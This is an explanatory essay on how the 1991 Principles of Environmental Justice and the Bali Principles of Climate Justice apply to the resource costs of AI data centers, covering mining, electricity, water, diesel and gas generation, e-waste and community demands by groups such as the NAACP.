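# Environmental Justice Principles and AI: Applying the 1991 Principles of Environmental Justice and the Bali Principles of Climate Justice to the Energy and Resource Costs of Computing

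## The 1991 and 2002 statements and the resources AI computing uses

Environmental justice is a social movement, and a field of research that developed alongside it, concerned with how pollution and other environmental harms fall more heavily on poor people and people of color. The movement's best-known statement is a list of 17 principles that delegates to a summit in Washington, DC, adopted on 27 October 1991 (the "1991 Principles"). In 2002 an international coalition of activist groups reworked that list to address global warming, producing the 27 Bali Principles of Climate Justice (the "Bali Principles"), named after the Indonesian island where the coalition drafted them.

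Neither text mentions computers. Campaigners and scholars nonetheless apply both to artificial intelligence because it runs in data centers, which use electricity, water and land. Data centers are buildings full of servers, and the largest can draw as much electricity as a city. Making the servers takes metals, chemicals and energy, and within a few years they become waste. Other people think the texts fit AI badly, or that the evidence does not support the charge of injustice. Much of the disagreement is about which principle applies, to whom, and which harm comes from which step in making and running the servers.

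### From Warren County to the 1991 summit

Activists usually trace the environmental justice movement to a landfill in Warren County, North Carolina. In the summer of 1978, illegal dumpers contaminated the soil along 240 miles of the state's roads with polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), industrial chemicals that cause cancer. That December, Governor James B. Hunt Jr. announced that the state would bury 60,000 tons of the soil in Afton, a rural community whose population was 60 percent Black. Residents fought the plan for four years with legal and scientific challenges but lost in court. In 1982, a broader coalition tried to physically block the trucks. According to a UNC Libraries exhibition that former protesters helped curate, the state brought in over 7,000 truckloads despite seven weeks of protest and more than 500 arrests.

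The protesters lost the landfill fight but drew national attention. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programs for Congress, studied four landfills in the southeastern United States and found that most residents were Black in three of the four surrounding communities. The Commission for Racial Justice of the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, had joined the Warren County protests. In 1986 it hired a New York research firm to find out whether the pattern held across the country.

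The United Church of Christ Commission for Racial Justice's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987) first examined commercial hazardous waste facilities, meaning those that accept other people's waste for a fee. On average, minority residents made up 12 percent of the population in communities without such a facility, 24 percent in communities with one, and 38 percent in communities with two or more or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Income and home values also mattered, but race predicted the location of these facilities better than any other variable the researchers tested, even after they controlled for region and urbanization. They put the odds of the national pattern arising by chance at less than 1 in 10,000.

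Their often-quoted results for closed and abandoned waste sites were weaker. Three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in a community with at least one such site, compared with more than half of the whole US population. The disparity was clearer in the cities with the most sites, such as Memphis with 173, where Black residents were heavily overrepresented.

In both halves of the study, the researchers compared who lived near waste at a single point in time, so they could not tell whether a facility had come to a minority community or whether poorer residents had moved in afterward because homes there were cheap. The commission concluded that race had been a factor in the placement of commercial facilities. It did not need to prove intent to call the result racism, because its definition, taken from a working group of the National Council of Churches, covered the "intentional or unintentional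 use of power to isolate, separate and exploit others." Under that definition, a company can commit an injustice without thinking about race when it picks a site for its cheap land and nearby power lines.

The commission also argued that a community with high unemployment is vulnerable to anyone who presents a waste facility as a source of jobs and development, and it found proposals to buy off local opposition with economic incentives disturbing. It asked the president to order federal agencies to consider how their policies affect racial and ethnic communities. President Clinton signed such an order in 1994, and President Trump revoked it in 2025.

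Four years after the study, the commission sponsored the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit, held from 24 to 27 October 1991. The United Church of Christ's *30th Anniversary* page puts attendance at around 1,100, including people from every US state and from as far away as Chile and the Marshall Islands. Other counts are lower. Benjamin Chavis, the commission's director, mentioned more than 600 leaders in *"Environmental justice movement" gains national strength*, written soon afterward. Grist's *The event that changed the environmental justice movement forever* reports that nearly 300 activists gathered on the opening day. The smaller numbers perhaps leave out observers and late arrivals.

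Some delegates described Black communities that had to relocate because of pollution, and farmworkers whose employers housed them on abandoned chemical dumps. Indigenous groups were fighting mines and nuclear tests on their reservations, and Asian immigrants had developed breathing problems after years of factory work. The large, mostly white environmental organizations had seldom treated these problems as environmental ones. For those organizations, the environment often meant wilderness. The delegates redefined it as the place where people live, work, study, play and pray. Charles Lee, who organized the summit, recalled in the United Church of Christ's *The Environmental Movement Changed Forever* (2021) that it had "confronted the systemic racism of the mainstream environmental movement."

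That redefinition explains why the text ranges from toxic waste to workplace safety, medical experiments and military occupation. It also makes the later extension to AI possible. If the environment is wherever people live and work, and not only wilderness, then the exhaust, noise and water use of a server hall in an industrial park all count as environmental concerns.

### The blueprint for Bali

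According to the United Church of Christ's *Breath to the People*, more than a thousand publications have reprinted the 1991 Principles, which also influenced a United Nations conference on environment and development. In 2002, they were taken up again during another UN process.

A coalition of campaign groups met in Bali in June 2002, when diplomats were there for the last round of preparation before the Earth Summit in Johannesburg. It included CorpWatch, a US group that investigates corporations, the Malaysia-based Third World Network, OilWatch and the Indigenous Environmental Network. Twenty years later, in the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's *Looking Back on Bali*, Meena Raman of the Third World Network recalled that wealthy conservation groups from the global North were the influential voice on climate policy. She said these groups criticized Northern governments but shared much of their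 outlook, and the suffering of poorer communities was overlooked. The coalition wanted a position from which to oppose what it saw as unjust solutions, especially carbon markets. "We drew heavily on the concept of environmental justice," Raman added, and she credited movements in the United States with much of it.

The International Climate Justice Network released the *Bali Principles of Climate Justice* in Johannesburg on 29 August 2002. In a closing note, the network credits the 1991 Principles as the "blueprint," and the text often borrows their wording. Bali Principle 19, which calls for public policy free of discrimination, repeats 1991 Principle 2 almost word for word. Bali Principle 25, on education, closely follows 1991 Principle 16. Bali Principle 24 keeps the 1991 opposition to military occupation and adds water, oceans and the fossil fuel industry's role.

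Some of the Bali changes narrow the 1991 principles. Under 1991 Principle 8, every worker has a right to a safe workplace without having to choose between an unsafe job and no job. Bali Principle 14 gives the same right to workers in extractive, fossil fuel and other industries that produce greenhouse gases. The 1991 wording plainly covers a technician who handles toxic chemicals in a chip factory, but the Bali wording covers her because of her employer's emissions, which have little to do with what endangers her.

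The larger change is in scale. The 1991 delegates wrote as people of color in the United States about the poisoning of "our communities and land." The Bali coalition wrote about a world in which those who did least to cause global warming suffer most from it. It divided that world into North and South, though its preamble also mentions elites within the South who overconsume and a "South" within the North that suffers. The coalition connected the two scales by arguing that people feel the effects of the fossil fuel economy at every stage, from exploration to waste disposal, and that climate change is this chain of local damage on a global scale.

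### Who bears the harm and who decides

Most of the principles that matter for AI make either a distributive claim, about who bears environmental harms and who receives the benefits, or a procedural claim, about who takes part in a decision, with what information and what power. People can have one kind of complaint without the other. If a fully informed town voted to host a polluting plant whose products go elsewhere, its residents would have a distributive complaint but no procedural one. If a regulator spread pollution evenly over a whole country without consulting anyone, the complaint would be procedural.

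The 1991 principles call for more than an equal distribution of environmental harm. Principle 4 calls for "universal protection" from toxic and hazardous wastes and poisons. Principle 6 calls for an end to the production of all toxins, hazardous wastes and radioactive materials, and for past and present producers to answer to the people for cleaning up. Moving a toxic landfill from a Black county to a white one would satisfy neither principle. Principle 9 adds compensation, reparations and health care for victims. Principle 12 comes closest to addressing how benefits are distributed. It calls for the cleanup of cities and rural areas and for "fair access for all to the full range of resources."

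The scope of Principle 4 depends on which version is used. The church's current version covers "the extraction, production and disposal of toxic/hazardous wastes and poisons," where "extraction" seems to apply only to poisons. In a copy of the summit's *Principles of Environmental Justice* that the Washington Office of Environmental Justice supplied in the 1990s, the word appears in a looser list and could be taken to mean mining in general. This difference matters to anyone who wants to apply the principle to the mines that supply materials for computer hardware. But the older sentence mentions nuclear testing twice and looks garbled, and the newer one reads like a correction, so it would be unwise to rely much on the older wording.

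The Bali Principles of Climate Justice kept the 1991 demand for compensation and added a new justification for it, ecological debt. Bali Principle 7 describes this as what industrialized governments and transnational corporations owe the rest of the world for using up the planet's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The argument is that the atmosphere can take in only so much carbon before the climate changes, that this capacity belongs to everyone, and that a few have taken most of it. The 1991 Principles contain no equivalent. The victims they addressed had an identifiable polluter nearby, whereas a farmer who loses a crop to drought cannot trace the loss to a single polluter. Ecological debt identifies who owes compensation in such cases.

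Two further principles follow from the ecological debt. Bali Principle 8 would hold the fossil fuel and extractive industries strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not they were careless, for all past and current life-cycle impacts of producing greenhouse gases and the accompanying local pollutants. Bali Principle 9 gives victims a right to compensation, restoration and reparation for lost land and livelihoods. A technology company is a transnational corporation and so can owe an ecological debt under Bali Principle 7, but it is not a fossil fuel or extractive business, so strict liability under Bali Principle 8 would fall on the company that drilled its gas or mined its copper. Bali Principle 15 is broader and calls for solutions to climate change that do not push their costs onto communities or the environment.

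Principle 7, the central 1991 principle on procedure, demands that people be able to take part in decisions "as equal partners" from start to finish. It names five levels of decision-making, which run from needs assessment through planning and implementation to enforcement and evaluation. Needs assessment is the most important of these because it addresses whether anyone should build a plant at all, and in whose interest. A public hearing on the noise limits of a plant that the authorities have already approved comes after that question is settled. Taking part in needs assessment also requires information, which AI companies have been slow to provide. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the use of leading language models in May 2025 went to models whose makers disclosed nothing about their environmental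 impact.

Bali Principle 3 affirms the right of indigenous peoples and affected communities to represent and speak for themselves, and Bali Principle 5 demands that they have "a leading role" in national and international climate processes. Bali Principle 21 repeats the five levels of decision-making in the 1991 Principles, now naming "indigenous peoples and local communities" as the participants and having them participate "effectively" rather than "as equal partners." Alone, this wording would be weaker than the 1991 text, but Principle 21 also adds "the right to say 'No'" and the strict enforcement of prior informed consent, meaning agreement given before a project starts, with full information and the freedom to refuse.

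The 1991 text mentions informed consent in Principle 13, in the same sentence as a demand to halt experimental medical procedures on people of color. A generous reader could extend the phrase to a factory or a landfill, but the Bali coalition removed the doubt by applying consent to decisions about land and projects. The practical gain is large, because an equal partner can still be outvoted, while someone with the right to say "No" can stop a project alone. The coalition left open who may give or refuse consent when a community is divided.

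Self-determination is a third kind of claim, a claim to authority. Someone who invokes it is saying that the land, or the decision, is theirs in the first place. Principle 5 of 1991 affirms the political, economic, cultural and environmental self-determination of all peoples. Principle 11 gives it a legal basis for one group, the Native Peoples of the United States, whose treaties with the federal government affirm their sovereignty. Bali Principle 20 extends the idea to Indigenous Peoples everywhere, with a right to control their territories, "including sub-surface land." Those words matter where a mining company holds a state permit for the ore beneath a people's territory. Bali Principle 18 affirms the right of any community that depends on natural resources for its livelihood and culture, Indigenous or not, to own and manage those resources. The coalition also opposed "the commodification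 of nature."

The last group of principles is directed against corporations and high consumption. In Principle 14, the delegates opposed "the destructive operations of multi-national corporations." The phrase may condemn only operations that do damage, or it may assume that such corporations are destructive as a rule. A multinational's data center with clean power and recycled cooling water would pass only on the first reading. Bali Principle 6 is less ambiguous because it names the coalition's objections to corporations, which are their role in shaping unsustainable consumption and their undue influence over national and international decisions.

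Under Principle 17, by contrast, the signatories themselves, "we, as individuals," should consume as little of Mother Earth's resources and produce as little waste as possible. Bali Principle 26 includes communities as well as individuals and also calls for conserving energy. Anyone who takes these two principles seriously has to consider the use of AI as well as its supply, and ask whether a given query, video or automated task is worth the resources it takes. Neither text explains how to judge that.

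### Energy access and moratoriums

Bali Principle 12, another addition that bears directly on computing, gives everyone a right to affordable and sustainable energy, explicitly including women, the poor, and rural and indigenous peoples. The closest equivalent in the 1991 Principles is a general phrase about fair access to resources. The Bali version gives households a claim against anyone whose demand makes power scarce or expensive. It could equally give a poor country a reason to build more generating capacity.

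Bali Principle 10 calls for moratoriums, or temporary official halts, on new fossil fuel exploration and exploitation, the construction of new nuclear power plants, and large hydroelectric schemes. It also calls for phasing out existing nuclear power. It does not mention data centers, so a campaigner who wants a moratorium on them has to argue that the principle extends to them. It does not name gas turbines either, since the fossil fuel moratorium applies to finding and extracting the fuel. Burning it comes under Bali Principle 2, which aims to reduce and eventually eliminate greenhouse gases and the local pollutants that come with them.

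Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, showed that technology companies buy more renewable power under long-term contracts than any other corporate sector. They also lead in contracts for existing nuclear plants and in agreements to buy from small new reactors. An operator that replaced gas with nuclear power would cut carbon emissions but still conflict with the nuclear clause in Bali Principle 10. Bali Principle 11 endorses energy that is renewable, locally controlled and low in impact, and a distant solar farm on a corporate contract meets only part of that description.

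Technology companies often present AI as a way to cut emissions. Under Bali Principle 13, any technological solution to climate change should be democratically accountable, ecologically sustainable and socially just. The coalition wrote the principle with carbon trading and carbon storage in mind, and the preamble calls the technological "fixes" that corporations promote "false solutions." The principle is milder, since it sets conditions for technological solutions without rejecting any outright.

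### Declarations without legal force

Both texts are movement declarations that no government negotiated or signed. Participants in the 1991 summit debated and adopted their principles, and thirteen organizations, including Greenpeace International and India's National Fishworkers Forum, endorsed the Bali Principles. No court enforces the texts, and no committee interprets them or checks compliance. A company that ignores 1991 Principle 7 does not break the law for that reason alone, although it may break a permit rule or a treaty that protects the same interest.

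In Principle 10, the 1991 delegates declared that governmental acts of environmental injustice violate international law, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the UN Convention on Genocide. The Bali preamble makes a similar accusation about climate change. These accusations express what the signatories believed the law should condemn, but they did not change the law. However, the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" in Bali Principle 4 comes from the UN's climate convention, which binds states regardless of the Bali text. The phrase means that countries share the duty to protect the climate but owe different amounts.

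The verbs in the principles vary from "affirms" and "calls for" to "demands" and "opposes," with no rule about which is strongest. The drafters set no thresholds, so nobody can look up how much nitrogen oxide or how many liters of water amount to an injustice. They did not rank the principles either, though some of them conflict. These would be serious faults in a statute, but they are normal in a declaration, which is meant to tell people who already share a grievance what they stand for. In the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation interview, Raman expected the Bali Principles to work through negotiations, lawsuits and street protest together, with local movements using them to put demands to their own governments.

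A claim that a data center violates the 1991 Principles is moral and political. Its strength depends on whether the principle cited is a good one, whether it covers the case, and whether the harm is real.

### From mine to scrap heap

The Bali coalition followed fossil fuels from exploration to waste, and the same can be done for computing.

AI computing's use of resources starts with mining copper, cobalt, lithium, gallium and rare earths for chips, batteries and wiring. The mines deplete and pollute water and destroy habitat in the mining regions. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), the burdens of AI's life cycle are concentrated in extractive and manufacturing regions and on vulnerable groups, while its environmental benefits tend to stay in well-resourced places. However, AI is one of many buyers, and the same mines supply materials for cars and phones.

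The next stage is chip manufacturing, which is concentrated in East Asia, the United States and a few European countries. Chip plants use millions of liters of ultrapure water a day and generate hazardous waste, and workers can be exposed to toxic chemicals. These effects are local, but the carbon dioxide from the plants' energy use has global effects. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) attributes most of computing's emissions to manufacturing and mining because data centers have become more efficient, though a turn to gas power would raise the data centers' share again.

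Electricity is the largest input in running AI systems. Data centers consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1.7 percent of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, and it includes all data centers, not only those that run AI. The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The carbon dioxide from generating this electricity does the same damage wherever the power plant stands, but soot and nitrogen oxides from coal and gas plants harm the people downwind, who may live far from the data center. The load is spread very unevenly, with data centers using around 20 percent of the metered electricity in Ireland and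 25 percent in Virginia.

Servers turn nearly all that electricity into heat, and many operators remove it by evaporating water. US data centers consumed about 66 billion liters directly in 2023, and an estimated 12 times as much indirectly, according to *Water-Energy-Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure* (2026); most of the indirect share goes to power plants. The harm is local and depends on the watershed, because a volume that has little effect in a wet region can leave less water for households and farms in a dry one.

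Data centers keep backup generators for power cuts, and most of them burn diesel. Their exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and hearts of people nearby. The generators usually run only for tests and emergencies, so their yearly emissions are often small, but a large site may have dozens of generators.

On-site generation differs because it can run all year. US developers who face long waits for a grid connection are installing their own gas turbines and engines, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. To keep the supply reliable, developers must build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the servers need. The turbines and engines emit nitrogen oxides and particles, which cause local and regional harm, while the carbon dioxide and any leaked methane cause global harm. Kauf found that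 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States lie within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people, so such exhaust could reach many people, but this does not show who lives beside the sites.

Finally, the hardware wears out or becomes obsolete. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* estimates that servers for large language models alone could add between 0.8 and 2.5 million metric tons of electronic waste a year by 2030. Lead, mercury and cadmium can leach from this waste into soil and water. The harm is local to the places where people dismantle or dump the machines, and many of those places are in poor countries that used little of the computing.

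## The case for holding data centers to the 1991 principles

Several US campaign groups judge data centers by the 1991 Principles but would accept one that met their conditions. The NAACP, the country's oldest civil rights organization, has done the most to turn the principles into specific demands. WE ACT for Environmental Justice, a membership group based in Northern Manhattan, had members at the 1991 First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit and states that the summit's principles still guide its movement. The National Wildlife Federation, another of these groups, is a large conservation organization of the kind that the summit's delegates criticized for overlooking polluted neighborhoods.

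### The Memphis meeting

On 22 and 23 August 2025, nearly 70 advocates, union representatives, researchers and legal strategists met at LeMoyne-Owen College in Memphis, and others joined online, according to the NAACP (2025), which helped organize the meeting. Elon Musk's company xAI ran a data center in the south of the city, and the NAACP was appealing the permit for its gas turbines. The NAACP has since sued over turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi, and a federal court has refused to dismiss the case, as Ireland reported in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026).

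The participants wrote nine principles, which the NAACP published as the *Tech Without Pollution Frontline Framework and Community Guiding Principles* (2025), or the Frontline Framework. They named the 17 principles of 1991 as its foundation and combined them with the Southwest Network for Environmental and Economic Justice's *Jemez Principles for Democratic Organizing* (1996). Forty activists who had met in Jemez, New Mexico, to discuss globalization set out these six rules for cooperation between groups of different cultures and politics. Under these rules, campaigners should include everyone in planning, organize from the bottom up, let affected people speak for themselves, support one another's causes, deal justly with one another and live by the values they preach.

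The Jemez influence is clearest in the last two of the nine principles, on solidarity and on "walking our talk," which are about how campaigners treat each other. Most of the others are demands on companies, utilities and governments. WE ACT's *Data Centers & Environmental Justice* offers only four principles, as a benchmark for data center policy.

### What the demands owe to 1991

Neither group cites the 1991 Principles by number in its list, so the matches below follow from wording and purpose.

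| Demand | Made by | Source in the 1991 Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit health protections, independent monitoring, access to health care | NAACP | Principle 4 (clean air, land, water and food); Principle 9 (health care for victims) |
| Residents shape decisions, monitoring and enforcement | NAACP, WE ACT | Principle 7 |
| Power to refuse a project, or to halt harmful operations | WE ACT (refuse), NAACP (halt) | No clear ancestor; Principle 5 (self-determination) and Principle 13 (informed consent) come closest |
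| Jobs do not excuse harm | NAACP | Principle 8, extended from workers to neighbors |
| Public data on water, energy, emissions, subsidies and ownership | NAACP | Principle 7, by implication |
| Limits on water and energy use that suit local resources | NAACP, WE ACT | Principle 3 (responsible use of land and renewable resources) |
| An end to reliance on fossil fuels | NAACP, WE ACT | Principle 4 for the air pollution; none for the carbon dioxide |
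| Affordable utilities for all | NAACP | Principle 12 (fair access to resources), loosely |
| No tax breaks for companies that harm communities | NAACP | No clear ancestor |
| Community-owned renewable energy and infrastructure | NAACP | No clear ancestor |
| Local, sustainable jobs | WE ACT | No numbered principle; the preamble mentions safe livelihoods |

The Memphis participants' demands on participation closely match the 1991 principles, but they wanted the people most affected to lead, with "clear authority to halt harmful operations," rather than to be "equal partners." WE ACT's "process for community refusal" also goes beyond the 1991 wording and is closer to Bali Principle 21.

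Under Principle 8, workers should not be forced to choose between an unsafe job and no job. "Jobs cannot justify harm" extends that idea to neighborhoods, because a town with high unemployment can face much the same choice when a developer arrives. But most of the neighbors will never work at the site, so they would bear the risk without earning a wage.

The demands about energy have the weakest basis in the 1991 principles. The 1991 delegates did not mention fossil fuels, the climate or electricity bills. Community ownership of solar panels or a microgrid (a small local power network) is only loosely related to the "economic alternatives" of their preamble and the economic self-determination of Principle 5. Bali Principle 11, on renewable and locally controlled energy, is a much better match. The Memphis participants also rejected "false solutions," a phrase from the Bali preamble. They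 did not name the Bali Principles among their sources, so perhaps these ideas reached them through the wider climate justice movement.

A demand that isn't based on the 1991 principles can still be a good one, but its supporters have to defend it on its merits. For example, if a neighborhood had clean air, full information and a veto, and an outside company owned the solar farm, it would be hard to say which of the 17 principles the company had broken.

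Both groups also left out parts of the 1991 principles. Principle 6 calls for an end to the production of all toxins, while WE ACT asks developers to "avoid or mitigate" negative impacts. A data center with a few well-filtered diesel generators might meet WE ACT's standard, but it would violate Principle 6 on a literal reading. Neither group asks anyone to use AI less, although Principle 17 calls for individuals to consume as little as possible. The groups direct their demands at suppliers and governments, which makes sense for a campaign, but they give little attention to which uses of AI justify their environmental impact.

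### The argument from cumulative burden

The groups rarely spell out their full argument for these demands, but it is roughly as follows. A data center pollutes, makes noise, and uses water and power in places where people often have too much pollution already. Those people did little to create the demand for computing, and most of the benefits go to others. The companies and officials responsible therefore owe them protection, a share in the decision, and compensation for the harm that remains.

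The claim about existing pollution came up throughout three online discussions in 2026, which drew more than 600 people, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Quarter 2 & 3 Report* (2026). The federation's account of the series, *The AI Data Center Boom Is an Environmental Justice Crisis*, argues that a permit may cover one facility or one pollutant, while residents live with the combined effect of dirty air, truck traffic, heat, high bills and poor health. One speaker, Amy Margolies of the West Virginia group Tucker United, described a proposed 1,600-megawatt gas plant that would power a data center complex and store 30 million gallons of diesel on site near a watershed. An air permit for the plant would do little to address a diesel spill, which she said could affect every community downstream.

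"Cumulative burden" can mean that burdens add up, so that five plants that each stay within their permits may together pollute the air more than one plant that breaks its permit. It can also mean that the same dose does more harm to people who are already ill or have no doctor. Abre' Conner, the NAACP's director of environmental and climate justice, seemed to have both meanings in mind when she told Asamnew, in *Q&A with NAACP*, that data centers "exacerbate the problems that are already in the communities."

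If burdens only add up, a ton of soot does as much harm to a healthy suburb as to an equally crowded neighborhood beside a refinery. The groups' case for sparing the refinery's neighbors first then depends on the moral premise that people who already carry more have a stronger claim to protection. If illness and poverty make the same dose more harmful, that premise matters less, because even an official who cared only about reducing total disease would have a reason to keep the soot away from the refinery's neighbors.

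In January, the NAACP (2026) recommended cumulative impact analyses, which assess the combined effects of facilities, wherever companies propose several in one region. It also recommended a ban on building data centers on Superfund sites, the contaminated land that the US government has designated for cleanup. When the Trump administration moved to put data centers on such land, Jacob Carter of the National Wildlife Federation welcomed anything that would speed up cleanup, but worried that many of these sites are in Black, brown and low-income communities that already have polluted air and water. Both positions have support in the 1991 text, since Principle 12 calls for cleaning up cities and Principle 4 calls for protection from new poisons.

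The claim that host communities did not cause the demand is usually implicit. The Memphis participants wrote that affected people should not have to "bear the brunt of subsidizing data center buildouts," and at one of the roundtables Shannon Heyck-Williams of the National Wildlife Federation complained that households pay for grid upgrades that bring them little benefit. The implicit claim is only partly true, because residents of host towns use AI and cloud services too. But a large data center serves customers across the country or the world, and its neighbors can account for only a small part of that use. The reasoning is closer to the Bali idea of ecological debt than to anything in the 1991 text, which places responsibility on "producers" regardless of who their customers are.

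In summarizing its roundtables, the federation wrote that the promised economic gains rarely match the burdens on host communities. Khalil Shahyd of the Natural Resources Defense Council, another large environmental group, told the first session that developers inflate their job forecasts by adding indirect jobs, many of them low-wage service work. Shahyd opposes these projects, and a session of invited critics was unlikely to hear much from towns pleased with their data center.

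### Which steps evidence could overturn

Three of these claims are factual. Air monitors might show that a data center adds almost nothing to local pollution, or health records might show that its neighbors were no less healthy than anyone else. Usage data could show who needs the servers. Tax receipts, payrolls and power bills could show that a host town gained more than it lost.

No measurement can overturn the moral premises. The groups hold that people who already bear greater burdens should have priority, that whoever causes and profits from a harm owes something to those who suffer it, and that people have a right to share in decisions that seriously affect them, whether or not those decisions turn out well.

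The conclusion's claims to protection, a share in the decision, and compensation have different grounds. Harm alone justifies protection, because Principle 4 calls for "universal protection," and even a rich town that did much to create the demand would be entitled to clean air. The claim to a share in the decision depends least on the evidence, because residents who learn of a project after officials have approved it have a procedural complaint even if the plant proves harmless. WE ACT objects to the secrecy agreements behind some projects for this reason. The claim to compensation is the easiest to challenge, because it requires a real harm that the town's gains have not already offset.

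Some of the groups also make a claim about the national pattern. In April 2026, nearly 120 organizations told Congress that nearly half of US data centers are in low-income communities, Tribal communities and communities of color, according to WE ACT's *Congress Urged to Reject Fast-Tracking of Harmful Data Centers* (2026). If about half of all Americans live in such communities, that figure would mean data centers are spread evenly. Studies of who lives near data centers are needed to find out. The accusation that developers target these communities, as the signatories say the fossil fuel industry did, depends on that national evidence. The argument for a particular town does not, because people in South Memphis can say that their air was bad and is now worse regardless of where other data centers are.

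### Conditions in a contract

The best evidence that these groups would accept some data centers is the NAACP's *Community Benefits Agreement Template*, a model contract between a developer and a coalition of local groups. Nobody drafts 40-odd clauses for a company whose project they will oppose in any case. The developer would have to

- pay for an independent study of cumulative impacts before it receives permits, and again at least every five years;
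- disclose its energy and water use every year and work toward running entirely on renewable or zero-emission power;
- fill at least 40 to 50 percent of jobs with local residents;
- avoid shifting the cost of grid upgrades onto households;
- pay into a community fund before construction starts and every year of the project's life.

A board with a majority of local residents and workers would control the fund, and the developer would have no vote on it. This is the closest the groups come to putting Principle 9, on compensation, into a form a company could sign. The template gives less power over the site than the Frontline Framework, which calls for "clear authority to halt." The board can demand information and issue a "Notice of Concern," which leads to an audit, mediation or arbitration, and the coalition can go to court to stop continuing harm, but neither can order a halt itself.

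The contract also pays a community for hosting a polluter, which is awkward given the movement's history. The United Church of Christ's commission objected to such payments in 1987. In an essay for Nonprofit Quarterly, an NAACP campaigner complained that fracking companies had won over local officials with school investments and small payouts, "pennies relative to the true cost of harm." Under the NAACP's terms, residents would see the data before agreeing to specific measures and would decide how to spend the money, and the payments could not replace anything the law already requires. These safeguards meet much of the objection, but a poor neighborhood will still be tempted to settle for less than a rich one.

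The demand for legal enforcement comes from distrust of promises. *Data Center Coming to Your Neighborhood?* (Mahoney, 2026) reports a seven-state survey in which 52 percent of Black voters expected data centers to raise electricity costs, even after hearing about a proposal to make developers cover their own costs. The NAACP also distrusts the White House's "Ratepayer Pledge," which it says nobody can enforce.

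Local NAACP branches have responded differently to data centers under the same framework. In St. Louis, where the city was weighing a $3 billion project, the branch asked leaders to ensure that Black communities would share the benefits as well as the burdens, as Brown reported in *NAACP pushes for tougher data center accountability* (2026). In Fort Wayne, Indiana, the NAACP opposed a 12-building Google campus whose proposed expansion would fill protected wetlands. The NAACP also applauded Baltimore's one-year moratorium. Its national recommendations call for such pauses "when needed," until a community has full information about a project, environmental monitoring and proper oversight.

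### The charge of opposing technology

The case for holding data centers to these principles is not necessarily hostile to AI, though supporters of the industry can easily read it that way. In the Indianapolis Recorder's *Indiana is sounding the alarm on data centers. Will the nation listen?*, Denise Abdul-Rahman, who chairs the Indiana NAACP's environmental and climate justice committee, wrote, "We're not anti-technology. We're pro-community, pro-transparency and pro-fairness." She added that there are better, more sustainable ways to build data centers, but that without rules companies will take the easiest path, through her members' neighborhoods. The NAACP's *Our Power and Data Center Decisions* (2026) also argues that the country can advance technologically without losing ground on public health and environmental justice.

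The reply is well supported. The Memphis participants asked for broadband and "public-interest technology" as well as clean air, and the NAACP presented its recommendations at the Consumer Electronics Show, the technology industry's annual fair in Las Vegas. The groups also do not want to send the pollution to somebody else. Before the Memphis meeting, the NAACP had demanded that companies work with communities or move, but Conner later told Asamnew that "it is not about relocating," a position that fits "universal protection" as the earlier demand did not.

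Some passages of the Frontline Framework are harder to reconcile with the reply. The participants wanted local, decentralized projects "instead of massive corporate hubs," and said the community must own them. No company building a data center for large AI models could meet those conditions, because such a project depends on large scale and corporate ownership. The participants also objected that AI displaces workers, and the template would bar contracts that support immigration detention or unlawful mass surveillance. Cleaner power would not resolve these objections, because they concern what the computing is for. The NAACP describes the Framework as a guide for people working to stop harmful data centers "and/or to build cleaner alternatives," wording that lets people who want better data centers work alongside people who want none.

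Companies have begun to negotiate, though with other partners. A "Responsible Data Center Collaborative" has met since September 2026 to write national guidelines on energy, water, community engagement and accountability, according to eNCA's *Big tech, green groups in talks over data centre guardrails* (2026). Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic. The environmental members eNCA names are the Natural Resources Defense Council, the World Wildlife Fund and the Sierra Club, all large and long established. The talks are confidential and will run until February 2027. The collaborative's guidelines could satisfy much of what the NAACP and WE ACT ask on power and water. The two groups would still object if the guidelines were voluntary or if people living beside the data centers had no part in writing them.

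## The case for climate debt and for a right to refuse the technology

The NAACP and WE ACT make demands about particular sites, and a developer who met them could build. Some campaigners and scholars go further, claiming that the companies running AI owe a debt to people who will never live near a data center but are harmed by the carbon emissions and mining. Some also claim that justice can require leaving a technology unbuilt, even when the builder offers clean power and a fair contract.

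### Who owes whom

A campaigner who extends the Bali idea of ecological debt to AI must also claim that rich countries and their companies run most of the computing while people elsewhere bear the harm. Some scholars call this pattern "algorithmic colonialism," according to *Expert Assessment*. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) describes Southern countries bearing the ecological disruption while Northern countries collect the economic gains.

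Such descriptions do not give the size of the debt, but Marshall Burke, an environmental economist, and his colleagues have estimated the climate damage. They found that US emissions since 1990 have cost the world more than $10 trillion, including $500 billion in India and $330 billion in Brazil, according to Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026). Low-income countries lost much more as a share of their economies. Most of the big AI companies are based in the US, but the total covers American cars, steel mills and power plants as well as computing, so only a small part of it can be AI's.

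The debt claim is easier to make for AI than for the steam engine. People who reject historical debt often argue that nobody in 1900 knew what coal smoke would do to the climate. But every data center built for AI dates from after 1990, the year Burke and his colleagues start their count, around the time governments adopted the first global climate treaty. Meena Raman complained in the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation interview that rich countries, led by the United States, refuse to accept their historical responsibility. A government could still refuse to accept it and concede that someone should pay for this year's emissions.

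The Mary Robinson Foundation, set up by a former president of Ireland, offers a different basis for the debt in its *Principles of Climate Justice*. It holds that those who have benefited from emissions have "an ethical obligation to share benefits" with those who now suffer the effects. On this view, a company can owe a debt without having burned any fuel itself.

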